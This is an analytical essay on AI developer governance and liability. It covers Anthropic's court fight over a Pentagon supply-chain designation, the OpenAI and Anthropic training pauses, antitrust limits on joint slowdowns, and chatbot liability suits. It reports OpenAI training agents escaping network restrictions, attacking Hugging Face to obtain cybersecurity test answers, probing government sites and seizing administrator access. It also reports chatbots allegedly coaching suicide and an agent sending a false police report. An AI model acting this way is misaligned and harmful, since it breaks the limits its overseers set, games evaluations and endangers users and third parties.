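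| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal trial court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

Both designations were much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Mayer Brown (2026) noted in March that the contract clauses behind the first designation cover only defence work. The Justice Department later conceded that contractors could use Claude for their other business, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

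Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Within three weeks, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the first designation and the wider bans. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war.

In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without calling them a security risk, and it first mentioned a supply-chain designation after the disagreement became public. A few days before Hegseth labelled Anthropic a threat, he had threatened to treat it as essential to national security. The day after he signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close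 here" on a new contract.

The government also changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael at first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no access to models the military was running, the government argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin found no evidence for that fear. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

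In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, started from the broader law. They pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case, health officials had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with them to fix the problem.

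The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that training a model to refuse tasks could count as manipulating it, even with "noble intentions". The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch didn't help its case, because the military will need new versions of the model and Anthropic trains each one. The majority also held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI.

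The two courts therefore disagree about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but their findings on free speech still conflict. Lin's finding rests on more evidence about timing, including the emails. The majority's reading of the statute is stronger than its account of the motive, because Congress wrote "any person" and "otherwise manipulate".

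Even so, this reading of the law is too broad. Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If ordinary safety training creates a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI supplier, and the main constraint would be the secretary's own judgment. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought that words such as "sabotage" confined the law to deceptive and subversive acts. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

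On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case and argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that supporters of a rehearing include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The court hadn't decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

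### When a mission conflicts with a state customer

The government has a serious argument based on democracy, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but can't remove Anthropic's trustees or founders. A commander also can't stop to negotiate with a supplier during an operation. Michael said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time, which would have worked poorly in combat.

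This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to threaten Anthropic's sales to companies whose work is unrelated to defence. A supplier that declines a contract hasn't vetoed anything if the customer has alternatives, and Hegseth said he had many.

Anthropic's legal form helped it refuse the Pentagon's terms. Directors of a public benefit corporation can give up revenue for the mission with little fear of a shareholder lawsuit. But the trust and the charter protect the mission only from insiders and investors, so Anthropic had to rely on the US Constitution and its many other customers to resist the government. A smaller developer that depended on federal contracts might well have accepted the terms.

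The refusal also didn't leave the Pentagon without AI, because OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed that deal's safeguards as "safety theater", though as Anthropic's CEO he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI could now face Henderson's choice too. Its Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures. If one of those measures made a model refuse a military task, it could count as manipulation under the majority's reading, even if the committee had good reasons for it.

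## Whether corporate structure changes conduct under competition

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Both companies have mission guardians, so having guardians can't alone explain why they acted differently. An essay on the legal blog network LexBlog attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form", since OpenAI had the more elaborate structure and didn't visibly resist.

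Beyond that one episode, the question is whether a mission-based structure makes a developer act differently from an ordinary company in the same position.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that corporate structure changes conduct would be a documented case in which a guardian or a mission duty led a developer to make a decision that cost it money and that an ordinary company would probably not have made. A pause after a serious accident is weaker evidence, because an ordinary company might also stop work to avoid lawsuits and lost customers. Signing a voluntary pledge is weaker still, because Meta and SpaceX, which have no guardians, signed the same White House Accord as OpenAI and Anthropic.

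There are also very few companies to compare. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic turned out to be clearly more careful than the other three large US developers. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so this pair would be the two most careful one time in ten even if structure made no difference.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic chose their companies' structures. As jeanne-s (2026) explains, both groups believed that AI could cause a catastrophe and that its developers should answer to society. People with those beliefs are more likely to set up a trust and to hold back a dangerous model, so they might have held it back at an ordinary company too.

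The effect of corporate structure would be easier to judge if the same people had worked under different structures. OpenAI comes closest, since it has been a charity, a capped-profit business and a public benefit corporation (PBC), but its rivals, costs and staff changed over the same years. Commercial pressure can also change the structure. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), OpenAI's leaders said they needed their December 2024 restructuring plan to secure more investment.

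### The AI Now comparison

Lévesque made the most direct attempt at a comparison, in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. The report compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' actual practices, and looks for an effect of structure in differences between the companies and changes over time. In the announcement, *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque writes that structure alone "does not force AI companies to walk the walk".

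Training and running AI models is so expensive that developers have to keep raising money, so they can't disappoint investors for long. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, though they also bring disclosure duties that shareholders and campaigners can use.

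The finding that corporate structure alone doesn't force good conduct is well supported. The directors of a public benefit corporation can lawfully decide most hard questions either way, and OpenAI's nonprofit board lost to the company's staff and Microsoft in 2023. But Lévesque goes further and says the companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". Anthropic put billions of dollars of revenue at risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

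A fairer test of whether Anthropic's mission prevailed is whether the directors expected to lose money when they decided to refuse. They had good reason to expect that, because the company's largest potential customer was threatening it. The refusal may have helped Anthropic's reputation and so served its financial interest in the long run, but if every sacrifice counts as an investment in reputation, no decision could ever show that a mission had prevailed.

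### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed its own work twice in 2026. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

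OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability. It used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work monitored. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI said it wouldn't pass this cost on to customers.

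The pause didn't keep Astra off the market for long. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking, and set out stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand was so heavy.

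OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by the most capable models, as reported in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). An agent in training had found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. Other agents had probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

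Nobody has shown that OpenAI's mission structure caused either pause. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require such measures, but OpenAI said that "we" slowed down or decided to pause, and didn't credit the committee. The committee may have pressed for the pauses in private. The two delays that it had formally requested by May are better evidence that structure matters.

Management had other reasons to stop. OpenAI had just attacked another company by accident, and by late August European regulators were demanding information. Siddiqui also cites public warnings from former researchers and resignations by employees. An ordinary company with the same problems might well have paused too.

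One lasting change at OpenAI gives staff more power to stop work. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's safety, security and research teams must pause a run if monitoring raises a top-priority alert and they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This should be much faster than waiting for a committee of part-time directors. But management wrote the rule, and nothing in OpenAI's announcement would stop it from relaxing the rule later.

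### Anthropic's restraint and its retreat

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations that maintain important software. The aim was to let them repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic could still charge these organisations, so it gave up only part of the revenue. It said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, hadn't required the restriction.

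Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can't have forced this restriction by outvoting management's allies on the board, because it first had a majority there on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced the restriction. The trustees may have supported it, but the public evidence suggests that the decision came from management.

By late November Anthropic had disclosed another delay, having put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by six weeks. Anthropic said no safety incident had prompted this, whereas OpenAI's pauses followed several, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic's delay is therefore stronger evidence of voluntary caution than OpenAI's pauses. Still, Anthropic revealed it while Dario Amodei was calling for laws to slow AI development, so it had a reason to advertise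 its restraint. There is no public sign that the trust asked for the delay. In August, with the same trust in place, Anthropic had said it didn't need to slow down, The Next Web reported.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards couldn't keep up, whatever its rivals did. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

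Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The trustees had no veto, and their directors were then a minority of the board. The structure therefore didn't prevent the retreat, and there is no public objection from the trustees to suggest that they tried to.

Anthropic backed away from its promise to stop training in the same week that it refused the Pentagon. It had the same founders, trust and charter in both cases, so its structure can't explain why it kept one safety commitment, even though doing so hurt the company, and weakened another. Competition is a better explanation, because giving in to the Pentagon wouldn't have made Anthropic's models more advanced, while a promise to stop training could have left the company behind OpenAI and Google.

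### Why each company releases when both would rather wait

Suppose two companies, A and B, each face the earlier choice of whether to spend three more months testing a model at a cost of $5 billion. The $5 billion is business that a company loses to its rival if it alone waits. If both wait or both release, neither takes business from the other.

Each untested model also brings an expected $1 billion loss to each company, because an accident at either one would lead to stricter rules and lost customers for both. It does another $5 billion of expected harm to everyone else. Suppose both boards give harm to outsiders 40% of the weight they give their own money. Each board then puts the cost of one untested model at:

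$1 billion + (40% × $5 billion) = $3 billion

The table shows the result for each company in billions of dollars.

| | B delays | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A delays | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −8; B: +2 |
| A releases | A: +2; B: −8 | A: −6; B: −6 |

If only A releases, for example, it takes $5 billion of business from B and bears $3 billion of risk, so it gains $2 billion. B loses that business and bears the same risk, so it loses $8 billion.

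Both companies prefer joint delay, which costs them nothing, to joint release, which costs each of them $6 billion. But whatever B does, A does better by releasing. If B delays, A gains $2 billion instead of nothing, and if B releases, A loses $6 billion instead of $8 billion. B faces the same choice, so both release. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A mission can change a company's choice if it makes the board give enough weight to harm to outsiders. If that weight is *w*, it is worth waiting alone when 1 + 5*w* is greater than 5, so *w* must be above 80%. An ordinary board that counts only shareholders' money sets *w* to zero and releases. A PBC's directors can choose almost any weight. OpenAI's directors, who must ignore shareholders' money on safety questions, should wait unless they conclude that falling behind a less careful rival would damage the mission.

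That exception is close to Kaplan's argument, which has some merit because a developer that falls behind may lose the researchers, customers and political influence it needs to make AI safer. In this example, though, if one company waits alone, the expected harm to outsiders still falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, because only one untested model is in use. Kaplan's argument is strongest when the careful company's customers would move to a more dangerous model. But any developer can call itself the careful one and use the argument as an excuse to continue.

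In the "assist clause" of its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI and start helping it, according to the Future of Life Institute. But to act on the clause, OpenAI would have to accept that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy, and its leaders have strong reasons not to.

A shared rule could work better. In the example, a penalty of more than $2 billion for releasing early would make waiting each company's best choice, whatever the other did. The EU's largest fine for Alphabet would be big enough, but California's $1 million fine would not.

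OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on AI without saying how to enforce them. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

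Altman and Brockman argue that common standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. They are right to address that problem, but without penalties each company would still have the same $2 billion incentive to break its promise. Cheating could also be hard to detect. According to 凤凰网, Pachocki concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses some of the gains from reasoning. Limits set by legislation, which Amodei calls for, could at least be enforced, although a US law wouldn't bind developers in China.

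### When a joint slowdown could break the law

Antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree not to compete, so rivals who agree to delay their products may violate it. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

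The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. But they have to prove an agreement, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough on its own. The companies' conduct before the lawsuit doesn't look much like the result of an agreement. OpenAI paused in August after its own security failure, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, and OpenAI launched Astra a few weeks later.

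An actual agreement would be riskier. Before the lawsuit, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui. The companies couldn't defend such a pact simply by saying it made the public safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous.

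The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could hold safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Altman's point holds for some safety work, because companies can usually share research on safeguards or warn each other about an attack without restricting competition. But a promise not to release a model before a certain date directly limits what customers can buy, so Amodei's waiver would matter most for that kind of promise.

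Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). An exemption could protect companies that met to discuss dangerous models but also agreed to raise prices or set safety standards that only they could afford to meet. With guidance, regulators could say which discussions they accept and still prosecute the rest.

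However, guidance might not be enough for a joint delay. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say it doesn't intend to sue, but subscribers could still sue. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a pact. The companies could lobby for that law together, because the Supreme Court has long held that antitrust law doesn't prohibit competitors from jointly asking for legislation.

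## Who is liable when an AI system does harm

Even without a new AI law, courts can make whoever is liable (legally responsible) for an injury pay for it. A developer that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to prevent them, whatever its charter says, and a founder with most of the votes can't overturn a court judgment. A large enough penalty can make a developer delay a release even when its rivals won't.

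### Four grounds for suing

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. An injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused the injury.

Under product liability law in most US states, the maker pays for injuries from a defective product even if the maker was careful, a rule known as strict liability. But a plaintiff who claims a product's design is defective usually has to show that a safer design was practical, which involves much of the same argument as whether the maker took reasonable care. A missing warning can also be a defect.

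A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the right to clean water or a clear road. A state or city usually brings the case, and the court can order the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to end it.

Consumer deception is a statement or practice likely to mislead customers. A state suing over it generally doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured.

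### One wrong answer

Suppose a pharmacy chain rents a model from an AI developer and uses it to run a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether two medicines are safe together. The chatbot wrongly says yes, and the customer suffers injuries valued at $2 million.

The pharmacy is the deployer, the company that put the model to use, and is the easiest party to hold liable. It invited customers to rely on the chatbot, so it owed them a duty of care, and a jury could ask why no pharmacist had tested it on common combinations of drugs. Blaming the software is unlikely to help. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares.

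The developer is harder to hold liable. One wrong answer doesn't prove a defect, since every model makes mistakes. The customer would have to show that a practical change, such as training the model to refer these questions to a pharmacist, would have prevented the injury, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The developer could also reply that it sold a general-purpose component and told the pharmacy not to use it for medical advice. Under US law, the maker of a sound component usually isn't liable when somebody else builds it into an unsafe product, unless the maker helped design that product.

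Both companies would also look at what the customer did. If the customer had read a warning against the combination in the box's leaflet, the chatbot may not have caused the injury. If the customer got past a safeguard by pretending to be a doctor, the companies could plead misuse. That defence works best when nobody could have foreseen the misuse, so it would be weaker here because it is very easy to foresee that people will lie to chatbots. More often, a customer's carelessness only reduces the award. If a jury put 60% of the blame on the pharmacy, 20% on the developer and 20% on the customer, the customer would get $1.6 million. If the pharmacy then went bankrupt, the developer would owe the full $1.6 million in some states and only its $400,000 share in others.

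Companies can shift these costs by contract. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's legal losses. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing discloses some indemnities with no upper limit. Terms of use may limit what a customer can claim, but they don't bind a stranger whom the system injures.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for "information provided by another information content provider". This is why people generally can't sue a social network over what its users post. The protection fits chatbots poorly because the model generates the answer, so the developer arguably created the content. The defence is stronger if the chatbot only quotes somebody's website. A pharmacy that uses the chatbot might also argue that the developer is the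 "other" provider, though this argument weakens the more the pharmacy has customised the chatbot.

### Garcia and Raine

The first prominent American case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, as well as the company's two founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Character Technologies argued in its defense that holding it liable would violate the right of millions of users to receive protected speech. Google said it had played no role in the death.

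On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of a lawsuit against Google and Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Such defects could include a failure to check users' ages, but not a character's opinions. The distinction is harder to apply when the alleged defect is that the chatbot kept a conversation about self-harm going, because that involves both the app's design and the chatbot's words.

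Conway also said she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. A case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis of the issue cursory. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* points to a "mountain" of precedents in the company's favour, in which courts dismissed claims that films, songs or websites had led somebody to suicide. The legal scholar Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

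No higher court ruled on the issue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's ruling is therefore one trial judge's view at an early stage, and it doesn't bind other courts. The litigation may still have changed the product. Character.AI barred users under 18 in October 2025, after several suits and parents' testimony in Congress, according to Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

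*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar claims against a much larger developer. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, with claims including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discussed methods with him, and that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending a conversation. If the systems did flag those messages, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

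OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and noted that its terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. It also invoked Section 230. These referrals help OpenAI on causation, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected a crisis and continued the conversation.

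### The states sue over ChatGPT

Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that shortly after the Raines sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Sam Altman and by what OpenAI had done since. But Florida sued on 1 June 2026. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida named Altman personally along with five OpenAI entities and is seeking damages, court orders and up to $10,000 for each violation.

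Later that month, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and New York demanded records, including on how it treats minors and keeps users engaged. OpenAI said it took the concerns "seriously" and would cooperate (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

Boone reported that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others, while posing as an agreeable and compassionate companion. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. No court appears to have ruled on who was at fault in the Raine case or any of these state suits.

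The states have an easier task than the Raines in one respect. A parent has to connect the chatbot to a death, and a jury may well think that a suicide had several causes. A state alleging deception can compare what OpenAI told customers about safety with what it knew. The penalty depends on how a court counts violations, such as by statement or by user. At Florida's maximum of $10,000 per violation, 1,000 misleading statements would cost OpenAI $10 million, and a million misled users would cost $10 billion.

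### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

All those cases concern a product that people were using. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on experimental models in a test. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, but product liability is a poor fit for the attack because nobody had bought the model and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in the test.

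Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued in San Francisco on 16 November. His complaint relies on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim requires a product to be on the market.

The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It allegedly ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. The complaint alleges that a culture of putting growth ahead of safety was to blame, and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control.

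The state's complaint also alleges a pattern of other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including some on foreign government databases that held health information and one on OpenAI's own systems, in which agents gained administrator-level access. It accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

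OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. Boone reported that its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also cited a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions, and said OpenAI had dealt constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint directly contradicts his account of those dealings.

OpenAI said in August that the incident hadn't affected customer data or how its products worked. Xinhua reported that Hugging Face found the intruders were seeking the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models or data. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers.

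The small amount of damage is a problem for the nuisance claim, because California law requires a nuisance to affect a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta answers that the danger continues and that any computer connected to the internet could be affected next. Courts have ruled both ways in earlier nuisance cases. California courts held paint companies liable for the danger of lead paint in old houses, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it thought nuisance law shouldn't be used to regulate products. A testing programme that a company still runs is arguably closer to a traditional nuisance than lead paint or opioids, since a judge can order the company to change it.

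The deception claim looks stronger, provided OpenAI's assurances were specific enough to prove false, as a promise of constant oversight would be. A promise to take safety seriously usually can't be proven false. Bonta also wants restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. Experimental models earn nothing, so the state would have to show that customers bought OpenAI's other products because of its safety assurances.

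Hugging Face could bring its own negligence claim against OpenAI. It would have good evidence of carelessness, but could recover only its own losses, such as the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. That might be a trivial sum for OpenAI, even if the same failure could have done far more damage at a hospital or a power company.

Some campaigners want courts to step in before that happens. In November, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI business and both OpenAI entities under the same competition law, asking for court orders but no compensation. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents such as an AI agent sending a false report to the Philadelphia police, and argues that no developer has a reliable way to control its models. Unlike Bonta, the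 groups can use this law only if they lost money or property themselves, a limit that has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

### Can the charity, the directors or the investors be liable?

If a court orders OpenAI Group to pay more than it owns, the Group goes bankrupt and its shares become worthless, but limited liability prevents its creditors from taking the shareholders' other property. Without this protection, few people would buy shares in a company run by strangers, because they could lose their homes after a single disaster.

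The OpenAI Foundation is also a shareholder, so it has the same limited liability. Courts can set that protection aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they rarely do. They usually require that the parent treated the subsidiary as an extension of itself, for example by mixing their money, and that treating the two as separate would therefore be unjust.

A parent is also liable for what it does itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant, the Supreme Court distinguished a parent that merely owned a subsidiary from one that ran the subsidiary's plant. Courts presume that a director who sits on both boards is acting for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's business. The overlap between OpenAI's two boards may weaken the charity's supervision of the company, but it won't by itself make the charity liable.

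The Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, belongs to the Foundation. US law can hold an organisation liable if it takes on the job of protecting other people and does it carelessly. If the committee knew about the warning signs in June and did nothing, a plaintiff could argue that the Foundation itself was negligent. This creates a bad incentive, because the Foundation could reduce its risk of liability by supervising less, although it would then be neglecting its mission.

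California's complaint refers to the Foundation and the Group together as "OpenAI" and accuses both. To win against the Foundation, Bonta will probably have to show what the Foundation itself did or failed to do. Suing it adds little to the money California could recover, because nearly all its wealth is in the Group's stock, which would be worth little if the Group couldn't pay. But it would let a judge give orders directly to the body that appoints the Group's directors.

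Directors and executives are personally liable for wrongs they take part in, but not merely for holding office. Florida and the Raines both sued Altman on the basis that he took part in the alleged wrongs. A director who simply failed to pay attention is more likely to face a shareholder suit, which wouldn't compensate the people the company injured. Companies normally buy insurance against such claims, and Sellers reports that Anthropic's coverage is getting more expensive.

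An investor that does more than invest can also lose its protection from liability. Google had funded Character.AI and licensed its technology, and Conway let the product claims proceed against Google and both founders, Futurism reported. The Raines' complaint includes unnamed investors who allegedly pressed OpenAI to release a model early. If that theory succeeds, investors who use practical control to speed up a launch could have to pay for the resulting harm. Such pressure would be hard to prove, because investors seldom need to put it in writing.

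### Harm larger than the company

Limited liability matters most for the worst accidents. If a developer's work carries a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $100 million, and the victims bear the other $900 million.

Suppose a precaution costing $500 million would remove the risk. It would be well worth the cost to society, which would avoid $1 billion of expected harm. But the company would save only $100 million, so a board that cared only about money would refuse to pay for it.

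Courts can't make an AI developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or destroys the courts. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making developers pay for the risk earlier. When a smaller accident shows that a developer was also risking a catastrophe, the court would award the victim punitive damages, on top of compensation, large enough to reflect that risk.

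In the example, the company escapes liability for $900 million of expected harm. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a smaller accident with the same cause that does $100 million of damage. Punitive damages of $90 billion after that accident would make up the difference, because 1% of $90 billion is $900 million.

The table compares this with other rules, assuming that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. It omits compensation for the smaller accident, which would add at most $1 million.

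| Rule | Company's expected cost | Does it buy the $500 million precaution? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence, with a 50% chance of proving fault | 50% × $100 million = $50 million | No |
| Strict liability | 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million | No |
| Strict liability and $300 billion of compulsory insurance | 0.1% × $400 billion = $400 million | No |
| Strict liability and $900 billion of compulsory insurance | 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion | Yes |
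| Strict liability and punitive damages of nine times compensation | $100 million + (1% × $900 million) = $109 million | No |
| Strict liability and punitive damages of $90 billion | $100 million + (1% × $90 billion) = $1 billion | Yes |

### Strict liability and the EU directive

Strict liability doubles the company's expected cost in this example because victims no longer have to prove fault. US courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, where serious accidents can happen even if everyone is careful. Weil argues that training and deploying the most advanced models should also count as unusually dangerous. OpenAI's reply to California unintentionally helps his case. If every major laboratory has trouble controlling its agents, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its rivals, but the activity starts to look dangerous even when developers are careful.

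The objection is that developers would have to pay for accidents nobody knew how to prevent, and might abandon useful work. This is somewhat persuasive for ordinary products, because their makers don't collect the full benefit the products bring to the public. It is less persuasive for a test that puts strangers at risk without their knowledge.

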